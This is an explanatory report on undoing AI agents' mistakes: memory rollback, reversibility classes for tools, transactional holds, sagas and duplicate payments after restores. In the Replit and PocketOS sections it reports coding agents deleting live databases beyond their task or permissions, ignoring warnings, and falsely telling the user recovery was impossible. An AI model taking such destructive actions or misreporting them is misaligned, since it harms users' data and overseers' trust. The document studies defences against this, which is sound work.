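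However, 27% of the repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the customer's last message with the repaired memory, so about 63% of all cases were correct both times (0.853 × (1 − 0.266)). A method that relied on a language model to judge what needed repair fixed fewer cases at first (77%), but about 68% of all cases were correct both times. Rerunning nearly every step raised the share correct both times to 78%, and took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. For a mistake that affects 40 accounts, the more thorough repair seems worth the extra model calls.

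### Restoring a snapshot

Snapshots avoid the need to trace anything. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a user's whole memory each time the agent writes to it, and an operator can restore any earlier version. The researchers had agents take in a long history and then answer questions as if the later part had never happened. On one benchmark, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 36% with a restored snapshot and 19% with the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part. As in Shen and colleagues' tests, removing the text worked better than telling the model to disregard it.

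Restoring a snapshot also removes everything the agent has learned since it was taken. If the shop restored Monday night's memory for all customers, it would lose Tuesday's notes from about 6,000 conversations, only 300 of which version 12 had handled. Restoring only the 200 affected accounts would be much better, though it would still erase any correct notes added to them on Tuesday. ChronoMem deletes later versions after restoring an earlier one, so the shop should copy them first.

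ChronoMem accepts requests in plain language, such as "go back to before the Paris trip", but on the same benchmark it chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time, so operators should select a version by its ID. Su and colleagues note that Google's agent toolkit can rewind a session but does not restore information stored for a user or for the whole application. Google's Vertex AI service does keep earlier revisions of individual memories.

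### Limiting what a new version can leave behind

Memory policy determines how much there is to clean up. Gupta describes four memory settings. Retention can be one session, 30 days or indefinite, and scope can be one user, one tenant (a client organisation with its own users) or everyone. Writes and user visibility are each either on or off for each group of users.

The write setting is probably the most useful during a canary. If version 12 can read notes but not write them, the shop has no notes to clean up after a rollback. But customers in the canary may have to repeat themselves next time, and the shop can't find faults in how version 12 writes notes. As a compromise, the shop could keep the canary's notes in a separate store that only version 12 reads, and merge them into the main memory if the release succeeds.

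A 30-day retention limit would eventually remove the mistaken return policy, but customers could use it for a month first. Global scope would be much worse because one mistaken note could affect every customer. Letting customers see the notes helps with errors they want to correct, such as a wrong address. But few would report a note that gives them an extra 60 days, and those who had seen it might expect the shop to honour it.

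### Conversations that began on the withdrawn version

Keeping each conversation on the version it began with suits an ordinary upgrade but conflicts with a fast withdrawal. If an email support conversation can stay open for three days, a customer who began one on Tuesday could still receive the 90-day promise on Friday. Gupta suggests targets of 30 minutes for rolling back a prompt and five minutes for a shutdown, and a switch that affects only new sessions would miss both.

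Moving open conversations to version 11 is faster, but version 11 then reads everything version 12 wrote. It might repeat the 90-day promise for consistency, or contradict it without explanation. If a fault has removed text from the conversation, as Claude Code's reasoning bug did, the old program can restore the text only if a copy exists.

The shop could resolve the conflict by treating replacement and withdrawal differently. When it replaces a sound version with a better one, open conversations finish on the version that started them. When it withdraws a harmful version, the program interrupts open conversations at the next decision point and blocks refunds. It then passes each conversation to an employee, or to version 11 with a correction. The shop would need someone with the authority to declare a version harmful, and enough staff to handle the interrupted conversations. It could interrupt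 fewer by stopping only those that mention returns.

### Preparing a recovery package

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore the old prompt. The procedure may include the earlier configuration, tool and interface versions, flag settings, and the routing state, which determines where requests go. It also covers whether the old version can read the new memory format, and any migration steps needed to restore service. If the new version changes stored memory, the team may need a snapshot or a reversible migration. This goes further than a bundle of settings, which leaves out the notes the agent has written. The proposed contents are sensible, but the paper doesn't report a trial on a real agent.

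The shop could rehearse a rollback on copies of its accounts. It would run version 12 on one set, restore version 11, and then send the same requests to that set and to one on which version 12 had never run. If the answers differed by more than the model's normal variation, version 12 would have left changes that the rollback did not undo. Tallam's experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

Few published systems help much with recovery. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 (about 6%) offered any rollback mechanism. Some of those 27 reverse changes to memory, while others back out of a half-finished workflow or undo effects on the outside world, so fewer than 27 may be able to restore the shop's notes. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what resources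 it required. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related controls, so the shortage probably doesn't result from looking only at papers about memory.

### Why AgentRewind keeps a memory of the failure

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery in agents that go wrong partway through an engineering task. Its program saves a checkpoint of the agent's text and working files before the model chooses each step. When the agent is stuck, it can ask to rewind, choose a checkpoint from a list of summaries, and write a short account of what it tried and what failed. The program restores the text and files, adds the account to the text, and lets the agent continue.

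Without the account, the agent would have the same information as before and could easily make the same mistake. In one task, an agent ran a catalogue generator with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it had to preserve. It rewound to just before that step, which restored the six files and kept its earlier repairs to the software. Its text now included a warning about the setting, and it finished the task. An agent that carried on without rewinding could not recreate the original files exactly. Another that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 attempts.

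The researchers compared the full method with partial versions on 82 tasks, using GPT-5.4.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restore text and files, and keep the account | 87.8% |
| Restore files but not text | 65.9% |
| Restore text and files, but discard the account | 51.2% |
| Restore text but not files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial restorations did worse than not rewinding. When the program restored only the text, the agent continued as if it had never made its later changes to the files. The shop could create a similar mismatch by returning a conversation to an earlier point while keeping the newer account notes.

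The full method also rescued 30% of 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, compared with 8% for agents that tried again from the same point. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82-task benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The shop also has a reason to keep some record of its mistake, because customers will remember the 90-day promise and an agent with no record of it may deny that anyone made it. The shop could replace each mistaken note with one that gives the 30-day limit and explains that the customer received wrong information on Tuesday. AgentRewind's own accounts carry some risk, because an agent that has misunderstood its failure will pass the misunderstanding on to the next attempt. The method also restores only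 files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a request the agent has already sent to an outside service.

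## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

A shop employee can correct an account note in seconds, but nobody can undo the disclosure if the support agent emails one customer's address to another.

In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the earlier state. For agents, the idea comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Researchers trained agents to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave, and penalised them for making other states harder to reach. The planning definition leaves out who has permission to carry out the later sequence and whether someone has already acted on the mistake.

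### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved the whole state, the actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the support agent changes a delivery note from "leave with neighbour" to "leave in porch". If the shop's log records the time of the edit but not the old text, the first condition fails. If the log has the old text but only managers may restore notes, the agent can't reverse its own mistake, although a manager can. If a courier has already read the note and left the parcel in the porch, correcting the note doesn't move the parcel.

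Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. Two well-known database deletions show how much this matters.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. The agent deleted the app's live database.

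Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database at the time for previews, testing and the live app. SaaStr says its team had never imagined that the test and live data were the same.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that rollback didn't cover databases. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he ran the rollback himself. Replit had saved the earlier state and Lemkin had permission to restore it, so the main obstacle was the agent's false answer.

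The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, which may explain the mistake. In an emergency, people should look for the restore function themselves instead of asking the agent whether one exists.

Other parts of the story come only from Lemkin's side. SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the deleted data, and says the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. Gupta says the agent invented more than 4,000 users to hide the loss, but Replit's response doesn't support that number. Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of prompts, so outsiders can't check what the agent's instructions were. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built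 test project, and heise online calls it a demo app that contained real data.

Replit now gives each app separate development and production databases, and the agent can't modify the production one directly. But when a user publishes the app, Replit applies any structural changes made with the agent in development, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database. An agent's mistake could still remove live data if nobody notices it before publishing.

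A checkpoint rollback on Replit restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database, which has to be restored separately. To preview an old checkpoint, Replit requests a branch from its database supplier, Neon, which describes a branch as a pointer to the database at that moment that needs no full copy of the data. Anyone with permission to edit the production database can return it to any second in the past seven days, or longer on some plans. Replit warns that this replaces the live data and that the user can't return to the newer version afterwards. If the user restores a daily backup instead, the replaced data survives, but only Replit's support staff can bring it back.

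### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The company's founder published an angry account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in an employee's blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

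The two accounts agree on the main events of this incident, the one Gupta cites about an access token left in a file. The agent used the token to ask Railway to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token carried far more authority than the agent's task required. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately, and the customer had no way to reverse it. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

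Only Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds, that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the conversation, and that account may not match the actual cause.

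Crane says every Railway token had complete authority. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Even by Abdelwahab's account, an ordinary token can be limited to a project or environment but not to a type of operation, so Crane's wish for a token that could only manage domains seems justified.

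They also differ about the backups. Railway's *Backups* describes copies that customers could schedule and restore themselves. Crane says these were in the same volume as the data and disappeared with it, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, though Abdelwahab doesn't state outright which copy it used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported the recovery within days.

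The recent data had therefore survived, but PocketOS needed Railway to restore it. Before Railway did so, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Other customers could not count on the same help. After the incident, persone950 asked in *Database Recovery* for an emergency restore of a deleted production database. Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. A customer should therefore not rely on a provider's private backups in its recovery plan.

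Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so customers can now reverse one themselves. The delay protects against the deletion of a volume but not against every destructive command inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing data to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables but leaves the volume in place. The customer asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received.

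### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes, which they used to classify 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. The table includes the support agent's tools, sorted by the same definitions.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example for the support agent | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Read orders or search policy documents | 333 |
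| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Edit a staff-only note after saving the old text | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Refund in store credit that the customer hasn't spent | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or an unlimited amount of work | Refund to the customer's card | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Send email | 115 |

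Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. This counts available tools, so it doesn't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

The shop's refund tool is in R3 because recovering money from a customer's card usually requires the customer or the bank to cooperate. R2 would also be reasonable, because the shop can write off the £38. Sending email is in R4 even if the shop can delete the stored message, because deletion doesn't affect what the recipient has read.

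A class measures how recoverable an action is, not how harmful it is. Most confirmation emails do no damage, although nobody can recall them. A refund in store credit belongs in R2, but thousands of mistaken refunds could still be expensive. Waghmare and Sufi suggest an approval rule for each class, but a company would also need to consider how much harm an action could do.

One tool can belong to different classes depending on how the agent uses it, so the program that assigns the classes checks a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. For example, a database request that begins with "SELECT", the usual command for reading, may still change data if it calls a function that writes. A call with several effects goes in the class of the worst one. A call to an unknown tool counts as R4 unless the tool has a trusted safety hint. If the shop gives its research sub-agent an email tool, the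 sub-agent is no longer limited to R0 actions.

A company can sometimes move an action into R1 by saving the earlier state first. Before the support agent edits a note, the harness would copy the old text and confirm that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the action stays in its original class. Restoring the old text wouldn't undo anything else the edit triggers, such as an automatic message to the customer.

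The scheme's boundary is unclear in this last case. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its main change and leave out incidental notifications, so the edit could remain in R1 even though the customer has received a message about it. The shop would probably do better to count the message when classifying the edit, since the customer may act on it.

### How far can a company trust the labels?

Tool servers can already use the Model Context Protocol to attach safety hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads, can destroy data or affects systems outside a closed environment. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with their own label. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The hints gave a more severe class for 85 of these and a milder one for 33.

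Some of the mismatch was inevitable because no combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 comparable tools in that class counted as differences. A refund tool destroys no data, so its author could fairly mark it as non-destructive, but the shop still wouldn't know whether it can get the money back.

Ten tools had both a read-only hint and an R4 label, and the shop should check cases like these first. The mistake may be in the registry's label rather than the hint, because Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance and still describe its labels as drafts.

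Their check of the registry found weak agreement. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and chose the registry's class for only 75 (51%). An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. One proposal put a browser search tool in R0 because the system had missed an option that saves the results to a file. Because the review wasn't independent, it can't establish how accurate either set of labels is.

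Sufi agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but with only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi accepted one and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. The review included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the whole registry. If the sample had the same mix of classes as the registry, the two sets of labels would match for about 74% of tools, mainly because most tools only read.

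People seem to find it fairly easy to recognise an action that changes nothing or one they can't take back. It is harder to judge whether a saved copy and an undo command are enough to reverse an action. An R1 label could give an agent a good deal of freedom, so the shop should test the undo procedure before relying on the label.

### Returning to the start or removing the mistake

Waghmare and Sufi ran tests of this kind on files, databases and browsers. In the file test, an agent edited a document, and in some trials a colleague then made another edit. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's work. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's.

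| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | No change, for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed and colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit erased | No change, for a person to resolve | No change, for a person to resolve |

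Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. Restoring the whole file therefore erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials that had one. A test that only compared the final file with the original would have passed all eight.

The file now contains S + A + B, where S is the starting state, A is the agent's mistake and B is the colleague's later work. Restoring the saved copy gives S, but the shop wants S + B. The two are the same only if nobody has done anything since the mistake. On a busy system that is rarely true for long, so a mistake is usually harder to undo the later someone finds it.

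The researchers saw the same problem in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files. An agent recorded a version (a "commit"), then a colleague recorded another. The undo command removes the latest commit, so it removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, but the history was wrong. Blocking the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

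Another Git trial failed even though nobody had done any later work. The agent made its commit during a merge, which combines two lines of work. The recommended undo restored the files and the position of the branch but not the markers Git uses to track the merge. If the programmer then committed the files, Git would record an ordinary change with no link to the second line of work. The registry had put this tool in R1, and the trial shows that the tool's documented undo procedure needs an exception.

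The database trials used SQLite, a small database program. When an agent created a table, dropping (deleting) the table usually undid the action. But if someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table deleted that row too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In this case there is no simple way to reach S + B, because the row can't exist without the table, so someone has to decide whether to keep the table or move the row.

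Another trial used a more selective undo. The researchers saved the old value before an agent changed it, and restored it only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This preserved later changes to other rows and did nothing to a row that someone had since changed. The shop could fix the mistaken 90-day return notes the same way. A program would restore each old note only if the current text was exactly what version 12 had written, and send the rest to an employee.

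Undoing only some of an agent's actions is harder when several companies hold the data. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newer customers no longer had accounts, but Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

In the browser trials, whether an unsaved draft survived the closing of its tab depended on details that the tool's description leaves out. An agent closed the tab, and the researchers reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting, was lost in all three. No single class for "close tab" can therefore be right everywhere, though the browsers ran under different conditions, so the results don't show that Safari itself was responsible for the difference.

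Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the trials show that each failure can happen, but not how often. Most cases had only two or four versions. All the edits happened one after another, so the trials don't cover two people writing at the same moment.

### Computing reversibility from relations between tools

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a human curator records how tools can reverse or offset one another, instead of giving each tool a class. Before the agent acts, a program searches these records for a way to undo the action. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1.

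| What the curator records | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w | Adding a label to an account, then removing it |
| The action can reverse itself while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the number of bags on a flight booking |
| Another action makes up for it at some cost | w × (1 − loss) | Changing a flight and paying the difference in fare |
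| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Using a single-use certificate |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the record, and the loss is what recovery can't restore, such as a fee. A recovery plan's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

Suppose the support agent wants to edit a note and give a customer store credit. The curator has set w at 0.99 for restoring the note and 0.95 for cancelling the credit. Cancelling the credit has a loss of 0.10, so its score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. POLAR uses the lower score, 0.855, and allows both actions. If the agent also wants to send an email, the score falls to 0 and POLAR blocks all three actions.

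Scoring by the weakest step prevents several harmless actions from masking an irreversible one. But it also gives ten credits the same score as one, even though cancelling all ten would cost ten times as much. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed.

Across the 979 plans that POLAR approved, the score took only four values: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The first two mark exact recovery and the other two mark recovery with some drawback, so the two pairs work much like R1 and R2.

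POLAR improves on a declared class by proposing steps for undoing an action, which an employee can inspect, and by checking whether the necessary conditions hold at that moment. Waghmare and Sufi's classes cover read-only tools and distinguish actions that need outside help to undo from those nobody can undo. POLAR treats these last two kinds much the same. Its rules count even handing the customer to an employee as an external side effect, which scores 0.

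Both methods depend on records that people wrote or approved, and neither tries the undo before allowing the action. Kang and colleagues call their recovery sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. If a curator recorded Git's usual undo as an exact reversal of a commit, POLAR would give it a high score even during a merge, when the undo fails. Adding a condition for merges would fix this, but only after someone discovered the problem.

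Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four models gained about 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. For the retailer, five of the six models scored lower, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

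In the retail results, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they had effects outside the system, though many customers had probably asked for them. A support agent that couldn't issue refunds would avoid mistaken ones but be of little use to the shop.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with POLAR's search for ways to undo an action. In a separate test with one model, the researchers kept only the strictest kind of record, the exact reversal. The airline had no records of that kind, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change something. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty. A weak agent may score better simply because it makes fewer changes. The benchmark also measures completed tasks, not harm avoided, so it can't show how many serious mistakes POLAR prevented.

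Waghmare and Sufi suggest that a company could combine the two methods, although they haven't tested this. The shop could use declared classes for most calls and search for a recovery plan only when an action is in R1 or R2. It would need to date its records and recheck them whenever a provider changes a tool. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer reading Railway's documentation would have put volume deletion through the API in R4. Railway's recovery of the data suggests that it belonged in R3. Since Railway added the 48-hour delay, a customer who notices the deletion in time can usually reverse it without Railway's help.

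## Can side effects be held back, compensated or safely retried?

Railway waits 48 hours before deleting data, so customers who ask for it back within that time can still get it. An agent's harness can similarly hold refunds and emails in a queue until a program has checked the task that produced them. For actions that must go out at once, the shop can prepare an offsetting action in advance. After a lost reply or a crash, the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through, so these failures need a different remedy.

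### Holding actions back until the task is checked

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats each task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle. In the prepare phase, the support agent looks up the order, edits the account note, and requests a £38 refund and a confirmation email. Cordon makes the edit in a shadow copy that nobody outside the task can see, but the agent sees the edit if it rereads the note. The refund and the email go into a queue called the outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the agent's authority for the action and the earlier results the action relies on.

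In the validate phase, Cordon checks all these changes together against the customer's request, the agent's permissions and the shop's policies. Because it has recorded which results fed into which actions, it can catch a fault that isn't visible in any single tool call. For example, the agent might read the notes of another customer with the same surname, summarise them, and put the summary in the email. The shop permits the agent to read notes, write summaries and send email, but not to send one customer's notes to another.

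In the commit phase, Cordon copies the edited note into the real account and releases the refund and the email. If the check fails, it discards the shadow copy and cancels both actions. It can also hold a single action for an employee to approve. Just before committing, Cordon records everything it is about to do so that it can finish or reverse the local changes after a crash. It doesn't resend an external action that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

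The prototype makes its shadow copies from files, so a shop that keeps account notes in a database would have to build an equivalent for those notes. When a tool call would change something Cordon can't track, Cordon either blocks the call or records that the change is outside its protection.

### What Cordon's tests measured

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in six fields, including customer support. Each contained one of five kinds of risk, such as a mass deletion or a routine-looking command that writes to a sensitive settings file. Without protection, the agent carried out the unsafe action in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while adapted versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 after the damage was done and missed 26.

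The same researchers built Cordon, wrote the workflows and adapted the competing defences, and Cordon's rules directly address the five risks. A perfect score therefore shows that the design works as intended, but not how Cordon would handle a mistake that breaks no rule, such as a £38 refund for the wrong kettle.

All 45 workflows were risky, so the test couldn't measure how often Cordon would block harmless work. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% both ways on the other). Cordon slowed the workflows moderately. When people approved every risky action, the average workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

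Cordon also recovered from five scripted mistakes in local files. In all 15 trials, it discarded the agent's changes in about four milliseconds and the task could continue. Git's usual restore and reset commands left stray files behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding a command that deletes stray files let the task continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git did not restore the files' permissions.

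### When the agent needs a real answer

A queued refund hasn't reached the payment company, so the agent can't get a reference number or learn that the customer's card has expired. If the agent writes the confirmation email now, it may promise a payment that later fails.

The shop can handle simple cases with ordinary code. The agent writes an email with a blank for the reference number, and the harness fills it in once the payment company replies. If the refund fails, the harness sends a different prepared message. This works only when the shop can predict the possible replies and none of them changes what the agent should do next. If the card has expired, for example, the agent should ask whether the customer would accept store credit, so it needs the payment company's reply before it writes the email.

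Conversation causes a similar problem. Cordon counts a final message to the user as an outside action, but a support agent often has to ask for something, such as a photograph of the kettle, before it can finish, so the harness must release that question early. A task with four such questions becomes several smaller transactions. The last check can take the earlier messages into account but can't retract them. Chen, Dong and colleagues don't explain how Cordon should divide such a task.

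Other people may also act during the wait. An employee might refund the same kettle over the phone while the agent's refund is in the queue, so the harness should look up the order again immediately before it releases the payment. Holding an action back seems to work best at the end of a task, when no later step depends on the reply and the delay is short.

### Preparing an offset for every step

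Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for jobs that run too long for a database to hold back all their changes until the end. A saga divides the job into steps that take effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating step that offsets it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) labels the steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and their compensating steps C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

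Suppose the shop lets its agent exchange a broken kettle for a slightly dearer model.

| Step | Prepared offset | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the new kettle | Release it | Another customer found it out of stock and bought elsewhere |
| Add £5 of store credit as an apology | Cancel the credit | The customer has seen the credit, or spent it |
| Book a courier | Cancel the booking | A £3 cancellation fee and a text message about the delivery |
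| Charge the £6 difference in price | None needed if the charge fails | Nothing |

If the bank declines the £6 charge, the program cancels the courier, then the credit, then the reservation. The shop has still lost £3, and the customer is expecting a delivery that won't come. An offset can also fail. If the customer has already spent the £5 credit, the program can't cancel it, and an employee has to decide whether to write it off.

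The other customer in the table loses out because a saga's steps are visible while it runs. Cordon's shadow copies avoid this for local changes, but they cause the delays described above.

A better order of steps would leave fewer side effects to undo after a failure. The charge is the step most likely to fail, so the agent should make it immediately after reserving the kettle. If the bank declined, the program would then only have to release the kettle. Steps that are expensive to undo or can't be fully undone, such as booking the courier, should come as late as possible.

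### SagaLLM and its tests

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents. In Chang and Geng's main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The program saves each booking's confirmation number, price and cancellation terms outside the model's text, because a model can lose track of them in a long conversation. It also records which bookings depend on which, so if the flight to Berlin falls through, it can find the hotel and train bookings that need cancelling.

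Chang and Geng describe a compensated failure as a return to the original state, but in their own example the airline may charge a fee to cancel the flight. The traveller would then have no bookings, as at the start, but less of the $5,000 budget for the next attempt.

Chang and Geng's experiments, from March 2025, used four planning puzzles from a benchmark they had written themselves, and did not make or cancel any real bookings. In one puzzle, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 1 pm triples journey times around the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which Pat leaves the venue for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already driven there, collected two friends and set off again.

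According to Chang and Geng, only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, because it keeps a permanent log of completed steps. But they also report that OpenAI's o1 found a workable, though less precise, plan without SagaLLM. The puzzles give some support for keeping records outside the model, but almost no evidence about whether an agent can repair the effects of real actions.

Kang and colleagues later ran a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of offsets in the customer-service tests used for POLAR. The average task score rose in 7 of 18 combinations of model and company, but it fell for five of the six models in the retailer's tests. They don't present their version as a faithful copy of SagaLLM, and, as with POLAR, the scores don't measure prevented harm.

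### Undoing failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that find and repair faults in cloud systems without human help. An agent may change something only if there is a way to restore the earlier state exactly, which is a stricter condition than a saga sets.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the program compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum,

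μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the importance of each kind of problem. If μ has not risen, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands one at a time, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a fault has a severity of 15. The agent shuts down a service and installs a faulty version, and the severity climbs to 24 and then 30. STRATUS reverses the repair, which returns the severity to 15, and the agent can try something else.

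Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that a completed or reversed repair never leaves the system worse than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo works perfectly. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Under this rule, the support agent could not send email and probably could not refund a card.

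Even a perfect undo leaves some effects in place here. The proof covers only what other agents see between repairs, so it excludes the period when the severity was 30. Anyone who tried to use the service in those minutes may have received an error, and restoring the old version doesn't recover a lost order. Chen, Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

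On two benchmarks of cloud repairs, both run on test systems, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents with each of three models. The researchers credit much of this improvement to the undo mechanism, which lets an agent abandon a bad repair and try another. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Apart from agents that operate clouds, the review found only one study of agent applications in production.

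### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose the harness sends the £38 refund request and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The payment company may never have received the request, or it may have paid the refund and its reply may have been lost. The customer could receive £76 if the agent tries again, or nothing if it doesn't.

Payment companies usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The company stores each key and, if the same key arrives again, returns the first result without paying again. This works only if the caller repeats the same request with the same key. An ordinary program does this easily because it saves the request before sending it, but a language model writes each request afresh, so its retry may differ from the original or carry a new key.

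*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference and the bank makes the transfer. A faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent, and the framework restores it from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The restored text doesn't show that the bank has paid, so the agent generates a new reference and requests the transfer again. Because the reference is different, the bank treats the request as a new transfer and sends Bob another $500, and neither payment looks wrong in its records.

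The researchers tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10 without one. A bank's duplicate check therefore gives no protection if the model invents a new reference each time. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. Ten trials with one model can't show how often restores cause duplicate payments in practice.

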